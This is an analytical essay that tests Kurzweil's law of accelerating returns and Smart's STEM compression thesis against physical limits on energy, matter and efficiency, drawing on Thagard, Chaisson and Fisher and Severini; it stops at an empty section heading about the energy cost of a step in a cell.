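# Accelerating returns and the claim that information processing escapes the limits of its substrates

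## What do accelerating returns, substrates and material limits mean?

"Accelerating returns" is the view that living things, brains and machines have processed information at an ever faster pace because the products of each stage help to build the next. The American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil gave the view its best-known form, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. The futurist John Smart holds a related thesis that the most complex systems of each era use less and less space, time, energy and matter (STEM) for each computation. He calls this trend STEM compression. Both men conclude from this history that when one technology reaches the end of what it can do, another will replace it, so the limits of any single material will not stop the growth of computation.

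### Substrates and operations

A substrate is the physical system that processes information, such as a living cell, a brain or a computer chip. When a cell copies its DNA, enzymes move along the old strand and add matching chemical letters to the new one, using chemical fuel for each letter. Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, puts the human brain at about 86 billion neurons, which run on glucose and each send signals to roughly 10,000 others. In a silicon chip, transistors process information by switching electric currents on and off. Lloyd (1999), in *Head and heart of the physics of information*, an obituary of the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, applies Landauer's rule that information is physical to all three. DNA, neurons and transistors register information, and the laws of physics govern how cells, brains and computers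 process it.

An operation is one elementary step of information processing, but authors differ on what counts as one. Computer engineers count instructions or arithmetic steps, designers of brain-like chips count signals between artificial neurons, and physicists count erased bits. These units have no fixed conversion rate. Even for a single machine, two counts can differ by a factor of 3,000. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) rates the general-purpose power of Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at only a thousand MIPS (million instructions per second), but rates its specialised chess chips as equal to a general-purpose computer running 3 million MIPS.

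Tegmark (2017), in *Substrate-Independence*, uses "substrate independence" to mean that very different machines can perform exactly the same computations, which is why engineers could repeatedly replace the technology inside computers without changing the software. He adds that a computation still needs some substrate, much as a sound wave needs some gas. Thagard objects that real information processing depends on energy, and energy depends on material substrates, so information processing depends on material substrates too. He grants that this is not a strict deduction, since "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next, and he claims only that substrate independence fails in important real cases.

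Tegmark and Thagard disagree less about computation than they seem to, though they also differ about minds. Tegmark is discussing which computations a material can perform, while Thagard is discussing how many it can perform with a given supply of energy. For example, two laptops can run the same program and produce the same text while one drains its battery in half the time. A claim about growth depends on the number of computations, and Landauer himself tied information to both the laws of physics and "the parts available in the universe". "Material limits" therefore include both the minimum energy an operation requires and the total energy and matter available.

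### Growth with and without a ceiling

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same proportion over equal periods of time. Its value at time t is x(t) = x₀e^(rt), where x₀ is the starting amount and r is the relative growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, so a quantity that doubles every two years has an r of about 0.35 per year. If r rises, the doubling time shortens and growth is faster than exponential.

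Many things that start out this way level off later. The standard model is the logistic curve, or S-curve:

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling and t₀ is the moment at which x reaches half of it. Differentiating the formula and dividing by x gives the relative growth rate at any moment:

(1/x) · dx/dt = r(1 − x/K)

The term in brackets is the unused share of the ceiling. The growth rate is still 99% of r at 1% of the ceiling and 90% of r at 10%, and it drops to half of r only at the halfway point.

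This makes the ceiling very hard to find from early data. An observer does not know r beforehand and can measure only the growth rate, r(1 − x/K). A slightly lower r with no ceiling would give the same value. To detect K, the observer has to see the growth rate fall, but while x climbs tenfold, from 0.1% to 1% of the ceiling, the rate falls only from 0.999r to 0.99r, a drop of less than one per cent. Perfect measurements would show that drop, but historical figures for the performance of computers, let alone of cells or brains, scatter far too much to reveal it.

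The slowdown then arrives rather quickly. A quantity that starts out doubling every two years takes about 13 years to go from 1% of its ceiling to 50%, compared with about 11 under unchecked exponential growth. Over the next 13 years it less than doubles. A long record of exponential growth is therefore consistent with either a distant ceiling or none, and cannot show whether a ceiling exists.

### Power, efficiency, density and total use

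One identity connects computation to energy:

operations per second = power in watts × operations per joule

A watt is one joule per second, so the joules cancel. The identity holds for any substrate, as long as both sides use the same unit of operation. For instance, Thagard reports that IBM's brain-like TrueNorth chip performs 46 billion synaptic operations (signals passed between its artificial neurons) per second on 70 milliwatts, which is about 660 billion synaptic operations per joule.

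Computation can therefore grow in two ways, separately or together. Suppose that a machine draws 100 watts and performs a billion operations per joule.

| Case | Power | Operations per joule | Operations per second | Energy per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 W | 1 billion | 100 billion | 2.4 kWh |
| Tenfold growth on constant power | 100 W | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 kWh |
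| Tenfold growth on constant efficiency | 1,000 W | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 24 kWh |
| Both changes at once | 1,000 W | 10 billion | 10 trillion | 24 kWh |

In the second row, the growth in computation comes entirely from better engineering, while in the third the owner has bought nine more machines of the same kind and plugged them in. Someone who knows only that computation grew tenfold cannot tell these cases apart. When both efficiency and power grow, their relative growth rates add, so if efficiency doubles every two years and power every four, computation doubles every 16 months.

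Efficiency is the number of operations per unit of a resource, such as operations per joule or per gram. Density is the amount of something per unit of volume or mass, such as transistors per square millimetre (on a flat chip, area stands in for volume) or watts per gram. Total use is how much of a resource computing consumes overall, for example in joules per year. In the last row of the table, efficiency and total use both rise tenfold, so higher efficiency does not necessarily reduce total use.

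Density can also increase without any gain in efficiency. If an engineer packs two identical chips into the space that one used to occupy, operations and watts per cubic centimetre both double, while operations per joule stay the same. Thagard puts the human brain at 2% of the body's weight and around 20% of its energy use, so a gram of brain draws about ten times the power of an average gram of body. This figure measures power density, not how much computation the brain gets from a joule. Total energy use is another separate measure. The philosopher Chirimuuta says that the brain takes a lot of energy for the body to run, but uses far less than a supercomputer.

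Density and efficiency are easy to conflate because, in electronics, miniaturisation has often increased both. Smaller components have less inertia, as Moravec explains, so they work faster on less energy, and more of them fit into a given space. The Acceleration Studies Foundation, which lists Smart's articles, accordingly describes STEM compression as an increase in "density and efficiency". The evidence for each still needs to be considered separately.

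### Three claims

Arguments for accelerating returns usually combine three claims. The efficiency claim is that each new substrate needs fewer resources per operation than the one before. The succession claim is that a new substrate takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits. The independence claim is that material limits therefore do not constrain the growth of information processing.

The efficiency and succession claims do not by themselves justify the "therefore", because both could be true and the independence claim false. Imagine a series of substrates that all run on the same power, with efficiencies of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, each step half the size of the last. Each substrate is more efficient than the one before, and there is always a successor. Yet efficiency never reaches 2, so computation never doubles from its starting level. Unlimited growth requires a further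 premise, either that the improvements do not shrink towards a limit in this way or that the supply of power grows without limit.

The power identity leads to the same conclusion. If operations per joule and available watts both have a maximum, the product of those maxima caps operations per second, however many substrates follow one another. Whether efficiency has a maximum is a question for physics. Landauer found one candidate for the limit, a minimum amount of heat that any system must release when it erases a bit, whatever the system is made of. Lloyd points out that a computation that never erases anything can in principle avoid releasing this heat, so Landauer's result alone does not establish a maximum efficiency.

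The independence claim also has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that growth does not depend on any particular material, so if silicon stalls, another material may take over. The succession claim, if true, already implies this. The strong reading is that growth does not depend on how much energy and matter are available or how much each operation must use. Only evidence about limits that all substrates share, or about the total resources within reach, is relevant to the strong reading. The history of transistors replacing vacuum tubes is evidence about succession instead, and records of operations per joule are evidence about efficiency.

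### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea is older than the electronic computer. The American historian Henry Adams proposed a law of acceleration in an essay dated 1 January 1909, which his brother Brooks published in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). Adams treated human thought as a substance that passes through phases, as ice turns to water and water to steam. Under what he called the law of squares, each phase moves at the square of the previous phase's speed and lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years. He allowed 90,000 years for a religious phase and 300 for a mechanical one, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase of about 17.5 years would follow, then an "ethereal" phase of about four, and thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another hundred years, thought would reach that limit in about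 2025.

Both dates have passed, and the arithmetic was unsound because its result depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60 months, or five years. Adams offered the calculation "merely for the amusement of guessing" and left the real formula to the physicists.

His essay nonetheless contains an early form of the succession claim. He wrote that around 1600 thought exceeded the greatest movement possible in its old channel, and a new phase began. He used a different kind of evidence, estimating that the force at society's disposal had doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900 by measures such as horsepower and calories. Horsepower is a unit of power and the calorie a unit of energy, so these figures measure total use, not efficiency. He also did not expect the acceleration to go on forever,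 and one outcome he considered was an indefinitely long stationary period.

The designer Buckminster Fuller coined the word "ephemeralization" in his 1938 book *Nine Chains to the Moon* for the way technology does more and more with less and less until it can do "everything with nothing", a wording that the design essay *Ephemerality* attributes to him. The efficiency claim, that technology does more with less, doesn't imply that it can do everything with nothing, which is something like the strong form of the independence claim. The resources a task needs can keep falling for ever without reaching zero, and may well settle at some level above it.

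Fuller was more careful in a later passage, which appears on the Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Dymaxion House Ford Museum* page. He asked for the most performance per erg of energy (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule), per pound of material and per second of time. He also expected humanity to live within its daily income of solar energy, which is large but finite.

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen later described a mechanism behind ephemeralization in *Technological acceleration* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 1998). If a new method gets the same result with less effort, some firm will adopt it, and its competitors must follow or fall behind. This explains why efficiency tends to rise, but it gives no reason to expect total use to fall. Heylighen notes that people can spend the time they save on producing more of the same.

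The roboticist Hans Moravec applied the idea to computers. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, cannot apply to a machine without transistors. Moravec's first chart, which he describes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), dates from 1974 and tracked the falling price of the transistor. By the late 1990s he was plotting the instructions per second that $1,000 would buy, which let him extend the curve back to 1900 and include mechanical calculators alongside microprocessors. The succession claim could now be checked against data, but the new measure used price where Fuller had used ergs and pounds. The price of a computer depends on wages, competition and the scale of production as well as energy and materials, so a fall in the cost of an instruction does not by itself mean that the instruction takes less energy.

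## How do Kurzweil and Smart argue that computation outruns its limits?

Moravec's chart showed computation getting cheaper through several changes of technology but did not explain why. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) drew a similar chart and proposed a general law to explain the trend. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, his points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year when he wrote. The machines used five technologies, which he calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

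### Kurzweil's law step by step

Kurzweil applies the law to any evolutionary process, including both the evolution of life and the development of technology. He starts from positive feedback, in which the best methods of one stage help to create the next. DNA, for instance, recorded the designs that had worked, so later experiments could build on earlier ones. In *Kurzweil's Law*, a short version for the website Edge, Kurzweil (2004) says that evolution created humans, who created technology and now use it to create more. Because each stage has better tools than the one before, he concludes that progress speeds up exponentially. So do its "returns", by which he means the speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power of the process.

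Investment adds another feedback loop, because people spend more on developing computing as it becomes more cost-effective, and this raises the growth rate itself. Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth also grows exponentially.

Kurzweil does not expect any single paradigm to sustain exponential growth in computing. Each follows an S-curve, and growth continues because a new paradigm takes over. He counted at least four such shifts in computing already. In 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would end no later than 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

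Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating: 15 year anniversary of the book the Singularity Is Near*, a selection of his own essays, gives an economic reason why a new paradigm should be ready before the old one reaches its limit. As the limit approaches, firms come under pressure and pay for research into alternatives. The next technology is usually already in use in some niche. Engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer make them smaller and keep the vacuum, and by about 1960 transistors had a strong market in portable radios.

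This gives the succession claim a mechanism, which a list of past handovers lacks. But research funding can only lead to an alternative that physics allows. Kurzweil accepts a similar condition in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), his reply to the writer Kevin Kelly. He says that anyone who extends an exponential trend has to make sure that the paradigms needed to support it are "available and will not saturate". On that account the law does not guarantee a successor, so someone has to examine the candidates each time.

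Transport is an example of a technology that reached its limits without a successor. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the law of accelerating returns applies to all of technology, but in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he grants that transport has reached the top of its S-curve. He explains that telephones, networks and virtual meetings now serve many of the purposes for which people used to travel, and that the exponential growth is specifically in the processing and movement of information. That may well be right about transport, but it narrows the law. Pressure and investment did not keep vehicles improving exponentially, so something particular to information has to explain why computing kept doing so.

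### What the growth runs on

The usual objection to extrapolating an exponential is that resources run out. Rabbits released in Australia multiply exponentially until they run short of food and space. Kurzweil replies in the 2001 essay that an evolutionary process draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources. One is the growing order of the process itself, such as better design tools. The other is the "chaos" of the environment, which supplies variety through mutations in biology and through human ingenuity and changing markets in technology.

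Both of these are inputs to innovation rather than energy or matter, and they may well explain why engineers keep having ideas. But running a computer takes energy, and building one takes silicon and copper, just as a rabbit population with an unlimited supply of useful mutations would still need grass. The reply therefore supports the view that improvement can go on for a long time, which bears on the efficiency and succession claims, but it does not address the objection about food and space.

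Order is also hard to measure. Kurzweil defines it as information that fits a purpose, and he points out that a better solution may use less data than a worse one. For example, a simpler scientific theory can have more order than a complicated one. So order has no unit, and a rise in order does not correspond to any particular number of operations.

The second law of thermodynamics implies that disorder in a closed system cannot decrease, which seems to conflict with ever-increasing order. Kurzweil answers that evolution is not a closed system, because it draws on the larger system around it. This resolves the conflict, but it also means that the process depends on outside supplies, and a material limit would lie there.

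In the next paragraph of the 2001 essay, Kurzweil concedes that matter and energy limit computation, but he puts those limits far off. He calls the maximum capacity of matter and energy for intelligent processes "a valid issue", says that civilisation will not approach it during this century, and expects it to matter within a couple of centuries. He writes that computation will keep growing exponentially at least until intelligence saturates the universe.

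### The mathematical model

Kurzweil's model has two main variables. V is the power of computers, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build them. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = kW, where k = c₁c₂. The solution is W = W₀e^(kt), so the feedback loop alone makes knowledge and computer power grow exponentially.

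To reproduce the upward curve in his data, Kurzweil adds N, the amount that people spend on computation, and lets it grow exponentially at a rate g. With N = e^(gt), the equation for knowledge becomes

dW/dt = c₂NV = k e^(gt) W

The solution that he printed has the form V = a(b^(ct))^(dt), and he calls it a double exponential. It is not one. Multiplying the exponents gives a·b^(cdt²), and the growth rate of that expression rises in a straight line. Solving the equation properly gives

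W = W₀ exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

Here the relative growth rate is k e^(gt), which does rise exponentially. Kurzweil's conclusion therefore follows from his assumptions, though his formula does not.

The double exponential comes entirely from N, so it depends on the assumption that spending on computation keeps growing exponentially. If spending levels off, the growth rate settles at a constant and the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. Spending buys chips, buildings and electricity as well as research, so faster growth in this model requires a rising use of resources. Kurzweil notes in the essays of 2020 that the number of chips manufactured is growing exponentially.

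The equation V = c₁W makes the stronger assumption that computing power (V) always rises in proportion to knowledge (W). Suppose instead that physics limits power to some maximum, V_max. Once engineers reach it, dW/dt = c₂N·V_max, where N is spending. If spending is constant, knowledge then grows linearly, but computers stop improving. Kurzweil's equations have no term for energy, matter or a maximum power. The model shows what feedback would produce without physical limits, so it cannot be evidence for the independence claim.

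He also fitted a curve to the twentieth-century data, for calculations per second per $1,000:

C = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This gives one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and about 2.5 billion per second in 2000. Kurzweil extended the curve to predict that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one human brain (by his estimate 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second) around 2023, and that of the human race around 2049. But from 2000 onwards he changes the unit to the simpler calculations that an artificial neural network makes at each connection, which he estimates are at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. He reckons that this factor was worth about six years of progress at the time, so some of the projected growth comes from counting a cheaper operation.

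### Large limits and short times

In the questions and answers published with *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil says that computation has limits, "but they're not very limiting". He estimates that the best possible two-pound computer could perform 10⁴² calculations per second even if it had to stay cold, about 10¹⁶ times as many as all human brains together. If it were allowed to get hot, it could perform 100 million times as many. The book itself discusses limits in a section called "The Criticism from Malthus", after the economist who argued that population outgrows food, and one of the section's subheadings is "A Virtually Unlimited Limit".

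A factor of 10¹⁶ leaves room for only 53 doublings, which take 53 years at one doubling a year. Kurzweil's own fitted curve is steeper, and extending it gives 10⁴² calculations per second for $1,000 in about 2078 and the hot computer's 10⁵⁰ in about 2090. By then $1,000 might buy more than two pounds of computer, but even a thousand times as much matter would allow only ten more doublings.

The same arithmetic applies to energy. Kurzweil expected 0.03% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth to meet the world's energy needs in 2030. Using all of it would allow roughly a 3,300-fold increase in energy use, or fewer than 12 doublings. Operations per second equal power times operations per joule, so growth in computation by a factor of 10¹⁶ on Earth's sunlight would have to come almost entirely from efficiency. It therefore matters a great deal whether efficiency has a maximum.

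In the questions and answers, Kurzweil also expects civilisation to reach the limits of computing in the solar system within this century, which is sooner than he predicted in 2001. It would then expand into the rest of the universe, and could saturate it within a couple of centuries if wormholes offer a way round the speed of light.

Whether he believes in literally infinite growth is a separate matter, and the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* settles it. Kurzweil considers there what happens if knowledge feeds on itself more strongly than in his basic model. If

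dW/dt = W²

then W = 1/(T − t), and knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date T. The same thing happens with any power of W above one. He declines to adopt such an equation, because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are "apparently finite", and he adds that the trends so far match a double exponential. He prefers

dW/dt = W ln W

The extra factor, ln W, represents a network effect. Each user of a network of n people gains a benefit proportional to the logarithm of n, so the total value is proportional to n ln n. The solution is W = exp(e^t), a double exponential that grows very large but remains finite at every date. Kurzweil made the same point to Kelly in 2006, saying that "discussions of infinity are not relevant" and that "singularity" refers to a horizon beyond which it is hard to see.

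Kurzweil rejects the equation with W² because he holds that a finite world cannot produce infinite knowledge. His preferred curve, exp(e^t), never reaches infinity, but it eventually passes any finite amount, including the most knowledge that the available matter and energy can hold. If finite resources are a good reason to reject the first equation, they are also a good reason to expect the double exponential to fail eventually. Neither equation can describe the whole future of a finite world, and Kurzweil's can at most describe the period before knowledge reaches that limit.

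### STEM compression

Smart reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Evo Devo Universe?*, his chapter in the NASA volume *Cosmos and Culture*, he compares the universe to a growing organism. He uses "evolution" for its unpredictable experiments and "development" for changes with a fixed direction, like those that turn an embryo into an adult. He classes STEM compression as development. On this view, the trend is part of how the universe matures, so he has reason to expect a successor to silicon from nature as well as from engineers.

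The chapter takes the four resources in turn. Smart treats density and efficiency as twin trends, so the table separates them.

| Resource | What Smart points to | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Space | The most complex systems have appeared in ever smaller places: galaxies, then stars, planets, cities and soon computers | Density |
| Time | New kinds of system appear at shorter intervals, and electronic signals travel about 10 million times faster than chemical ones in the brain | Speed |
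| Energy | Later systems have more power flowing through each gram, and new substrates work through weaker physical bonds | Density for power per gram; efficiency, indirectly, for the bonds |
| Matter | DNA folds tightly inside cells, cities concentrate people and goods, and chips hold more components | Density and efficiency |

Much of this argument concerns density. The figures for power per gram are estimates by the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson. A machine can draw more power per gram without performing more operations per joule.

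Smart tries to show that energy efficiency rises across all substrates mainly by ranking the bonds they use. Matter in stars changes through nuclear forces, molecules through chemical bonds, cells through weaker attachments, brains by adjusting the connections between neurons, and computers by steering electrons through gates. He argues that each level uses much less binding energy than the one before to create and process information. He lists peptide bonds among the weaker attachments in cells, which is doubtful because they are themselves covalent chemical bonds. A larger problem is that bond strength alone does not determine how much energy an operation uses. That also depends on how many bonds or particles have to change each time, and a single nerve impulse moves a great many charged atoms across a membrane. To support the efficiency claim, Smart would need figures for joules per operation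 at every level.

Smart knows that the evidence is thin. He writes that STEM compression models need to become "much more quantifiable and predictive" across substrates before anyone can validate them. He calls his wider picture of a developing universe a "just so" story that readers should treat with caution until they can evaluate it more objectively.

### The highest S-curve

Smart is more explicit about limits than Kurzweil. His "law" of locally asymptotic computation (the quotation marks are his) holds that computation in the most advanced place in a region accelerates towards the maximum that physics allows. "Locally" refers to that place, for example the Earth, and "asymptotic" to the approach to a final state that is as compact and efficient as possible.

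A diagram in the chapter shows how he thinks this works. Many short curves run along the bottom, one for each computing substrate. Some are S-curves, for substrates that level off and become the stable base for the next level, as chemistry did for cells. Others, which he calls B-curves, are for substrates that die out. A single J-shaped curve above them, which keeps getting steeper, represents the leading edge of computation. It keeps accelerating because computation jumps to new, more compact substrates, each with a steeper S-curve than the last.

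This picture illustrates the succession claim, and it would seem to illustrate the independence claim only if Smart had cut off the upper curve at the right moment. He writes that in a universe with physical limits there must be some "highest" S-curve, belonging to the most compressed form of ordinary matter that can compute. Speculative writers call such optimal material computronium. Smart sees black holes as the only substrate beyond computronium, and the acceleration has to stop there. Elsewhere in the chapter he states the general principle that acceleration "cannot continue forever in a universe of finite physical resources and dimensions".

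He cites early work suggesting that this point may be only hundreds of years away. He adds that the last stage might seem very long to the minds living through it, since they would think much faster than people do. But thinking faster would not increase the total number of operations possible.

In Smart's version, computation is therefore only temporarily independent of its substrate's limits. It can grow past the ceiling of one substrate as long as there is another to move to. Once it reaches the substrate with the highest S-curve, it is bound by that substrate's limits. Smart concedes this in his own law, with its clause about "finite local physical resources".

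### Outward or inward

Kurzweil expects computation to spread outward and turn more and more matter into computers, while Smart expects it to shrink inward. Smart calls his view the transcension hypothesis because advanced intelligence would eventually leave the visible universe, and he contrasts it with the expansion hypothesis that most writers take for granted.

Kurzweil expects both factors in the power identity to grow. Better substrates give more operations per joule, and expansion brings more joules. Smart relies mainly on getting more computation out of a small region, so his forecast depends almost entirely on the efficiency claim.

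Expansion into space has a serious weakness, which Kurzweil partly acknowledges when he brings in wormholes. Nothing can travel faster than light through ordinary space, so after t years a civilisation can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light years. If matter is spread evenly, the amount within reach grows as t³. This is fast for the first few years, but each doubling of the volume requires a radius 26% larger. After 1,000 years of expansion at nearly the speed of light, the next doubling takes 260 years, and after a million years it takes 260,000. Such growth eventually falls behind any exponential, so without a way round the speed of light, expansion adds a great deal of computing but cannot keep the total doubling on schedule.

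Smart gives a different reason for an intelligence to look inward: the more of the universe it has studied, the less it will find that is new. He cites an estimate by the astronomer Martin Harwit which implies that observers could find nearly all kinds of astronomical phenomena as early as 2200. An intelligence would then learn more by building faster and denser simulations at home than by traveling. This assumes that it wants new information. An intelligence that wanted more computing for its own sake, or more security, would still have a use for distant matter.

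Kurzweil and Smart both try to reconcile their forecasts with the lack of evidence for alien civilisations. Kurzweil concludes that humans are probably alone, because a civilisation that filled the universe would be hard to miss. Smart suggests that other civilisations may have existed but turned inward and become undetectable. The lack of evidence is consistent with both explanations for now. Smart believes that the search for extraterrestrial signals can test his explanation in the coming decades.

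### The shared argument

Despite this disagreement, the core of the argument is the same for both, and it goes roughly as follows.

1. Each stage of information processing supplies tools that speed up the making of the next. *This needs evidence*, from the history of life and technology.
2. Every substrate has a ceiling. Both authors accept this, and so do their critics.
3. When a substrate nears its ceiling, a better one is ready to take over. This is the succession claim. *It needs evidence*, and past handovers can only make the next one likely.
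4. Each new substrate uses less space, time, energy and matter per operation. This is the efficiency claim. *It needs evidence*, in the form of measurements in a single unit across substrates. Kurzweil's dollars and Smart's densities do not supply it.
5. The gains never shrink towards a final limit, or the supply of energy and matter grows without end. *This needs evidence*, above all from physics.
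6. Material limits therefore do not constrain the growth of information processing. This is the independence claim in its strong form. It needs no evidence of its own, because it rests on the steps above.

The argument fails at step 5, which its own defenders contradict. Kurzweil says that matter and energy have a maximum capacity, and Smart says that there is a highest S-curve. They defend a weaker step, that the limits shared by all substrates lie far above present levels of computing. This supports only the weaker conclusion that material limits will not stop growth *soon*. Kurzweil's "soon" covers some decades for the solar system, and Smart's covers a few centuries.

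The weaker conclusion is still a large claim, and it could be true, but it requires steps 3 and 4 to hold until the final limit. If the last good substrate that engineers can build falls well short of what physics allows, growth will stall early, however high the physical limit is.

### From a hardware trend to a law of the universe

Fisher and Severini (2025), of Georgetown University's government department, trace in *Making AI Inevitable* how an argument about the price of computers became one about the fate of the cosmos. They read debates about the future of AI as disagreements about history more than about technology. They say the movement that expects a technological singularity grew up in the 1980s and 1990s, partly out of the exponential trends in computer hardware. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared in print that the singularity was inevitable, although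 nobody could yet predict the technical route to it. Kurzweil then took Moore's law as a template, distinguished the S-curve of each technology from the exponential growth of the whole series, and extended the pattern back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang. *The Singularity Is Near* divides this history into six epochs, from "Physics and Chemistry" to "The Universe Wakes Up".

Fisher and Severini think that by that point Kurzweil has turned a reflection on hardware into a purpose built into the universe. They call his position strong transformationalism, the belief that a radical change is bound to come. In a weaker form of the belief, the change is likely if certain conditions hold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, made it conditional on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically possible. Fisher and Severini argue that the stronger belief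 survives even among people who avoid Kurzweil's language. Bostrom relied on surveys of experts who may well have absorbed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has written of "Moore's Law for everything".

The extension to the whole universe also changes what the charts measure, so it is weaker evidence than a longer run of the same data would be. The hardware chart plots calculations per second per $1,000, while the cosmic charts plot the time between events that somebody considered important, such as the first cells or the printing press. In his notes to the book, Kurzweil describes how the forecaster Theodore Modis combined 203 events from thirteen lists into 28 milestones. Using many lists reduces the influence of any one author's taste, but all the authors live in the present and probably know recent events in finer detail than ancient ones. Kurzweil told Kelly that these event charts show only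 that change has accelerated and cannot validly be extended into the future, so by his own account they add nothing to the forecast for computing.

Modis later became Kurzweil's most persistent critic, arguing in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that every natural exponential turns out to be an S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when growth will level off. Fisher and Severini criticize Modis as much as Kurzweil. They think that fitting one kind of curve to all of history, whether exponential or S-shaped, assumes what the curve was supposed to explain.

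Kurzweil's best reply is to give up the cosmology and rely on arguments already in his 2001 essay. He writes that words like "destiny" describe the end result and are not the basis of his predictions. The driving force is economic. Slightly better products sell, firms that fall behind go out of business, and millions of small advances add up. He answers the objection that nobody can forecast inventions by comparing technology to a gas. No one can predict the path of a single molecule, but physicists predict the behaviour of the whole gas very well. Similarly, he says, the overall progress of information technology can be predictable although individual projects are not.

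This defence works better within a paradigm than between paradigms. Thousands of teams worked on shrinking transistors, so their successes and failures could average out into a smooth trend, as molecules do. Changes of paradigm are rare, and Kurzweil's record of computing contains only four, all successful. If we knew nothing else about these changes and treated them as comparable trials, a standard probability rule due to Laplace would give a 5 in 6 chance that the next one succeeds and a 1 in 2 chance that the next five all do. This supports the succession claim fairly well for one more step, but much less well for a century of steps. Even these odds assume that future changes will resemble the first four, in which engineers replaced a technology whose limits were its own, such as the smallest tube that could hold a vacuum, and none of which tested a limit that all substrates share.

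## Did each step from cells to brains to machines need less energy and matter?

Kurzweil and Smart trace information processing through chemistry, cells, nervous systems, language and writing, and electronic machines. The efficiency claim is that each stage needed fewer resources per operation than the one before. Checking this requires knowing how much energy, time and matter each stage uses per operation.

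Two of the five stages have no such figures. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) treats a biological process as computation if it is reliable and repeatable, and especially if it works like a digital operation. Nobody has a record of the chemistry before the first cells from which to count such processes. Language and writing carry and store information, but speakers and readers process it with their brains, so the energy per operation is still the brain's. The test is therefore limited to cells, brains and machines.

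### Energy flow per gram

Smart's figures for power per gram come from *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver* (Chaisson, 2011), which proposes to measure the complexity of any system by its energy rate density, the energy that flows through it per second divided by its mass. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (Chaisson, 2014) explains that total energy would give the wrong ranking, because a star has far more energy than a flower but is less complicated. Chaisson works in ergs per second per gram, and 10,000 of these make one watt per kilogram.

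| System | Ergs per second per gram | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| Sun | 2 | 0.0002 |
| Plants | 900 | 0.09 |
| Animals | 40,000 | 4 |
| Human brain | 140,000 | 14 |
| Human society | 500,000 | 50 |

The brain's figure comes from dividing about 20 watts by about 1.4 kilograms, and the others are Chaisson's averages. The figure for society is roughly the world's energy use divided by the mass of human bodies alone. It would be far smaller if the mass included the buildings and machines that use most of this energy.

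Smart extends the series to electronics and cites a computer chip with about ten million times the energy rate density of the human brain, which would be 140 kilowatts per gram. Nvidia rates its B200, an AI chip introduced in 2024, at up to 1,000 watts. Its processor contains about three grams of silicon, so each gram draws some 330 watts, about 24,000 times as much as a gram of brain. The ratio reaches ten million only if one counts little more than the thin layer that holds the transistors. A whole laptop that weighs 2.2 kilograms and draws 60 watts has an energy rate density of 27 watts per kilogram, only about twice the brain's.

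Even the correct ratio would not support the efficiency claim, because it measures energy per gram and the claim concerns energy per operation. The two are related as follows:

energy rate density = (operations per second per gram) ÷ (operations per joule)

Energy rate density rises when a gram performs more operations, but also when each operation wastes more energy. If an engineer redesigns a chip to do the same work on half the power, its energy rate density halves. In *Reexamining "Free Energy Rate Density" as a Complexity Metric* (2023), the physician Ken Solis similarly objects that many of Chaisson's figures include wasted energy, so a more efficient system can appear less complex. He also finds the argument circular, because Chaisson does not check his measure against any other measure of complexity.

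Smart says electronic signals are ten million times as fast as the brain's chemical ones, and a chip has ten million times the brain's energy flow per gram. If operations per gram rise in proportion to signal speed, the two factors cancel in the formula above, and the chip performs no more operations per joule than the brain.

Chaisson uses energy flow as a sign of complexity, but he does not claim that operations came to need less energy or matter. He thinks each kind of system has an optimum range of energy flow, since too little starves the system and too much destroys it. He describes the path that led to humans as aimless, whereas Smart sees it as development in a fixed direction.

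It is unclear whether energy rate density rose steadily through the history of life. Kempes and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that energy rate density increases with size among bacteria, levels off among larger single-celled organisms, and decreases with size among multicellular plants and animals. When they arranged the groups by date of first appearance, the averages rose and then fell, and the groups largely overlapped. They ask whether a species should be "proud or ashamed" of its energy rate density, since the answer depends on what the species does with the energy.

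### The cost of one step in a cell

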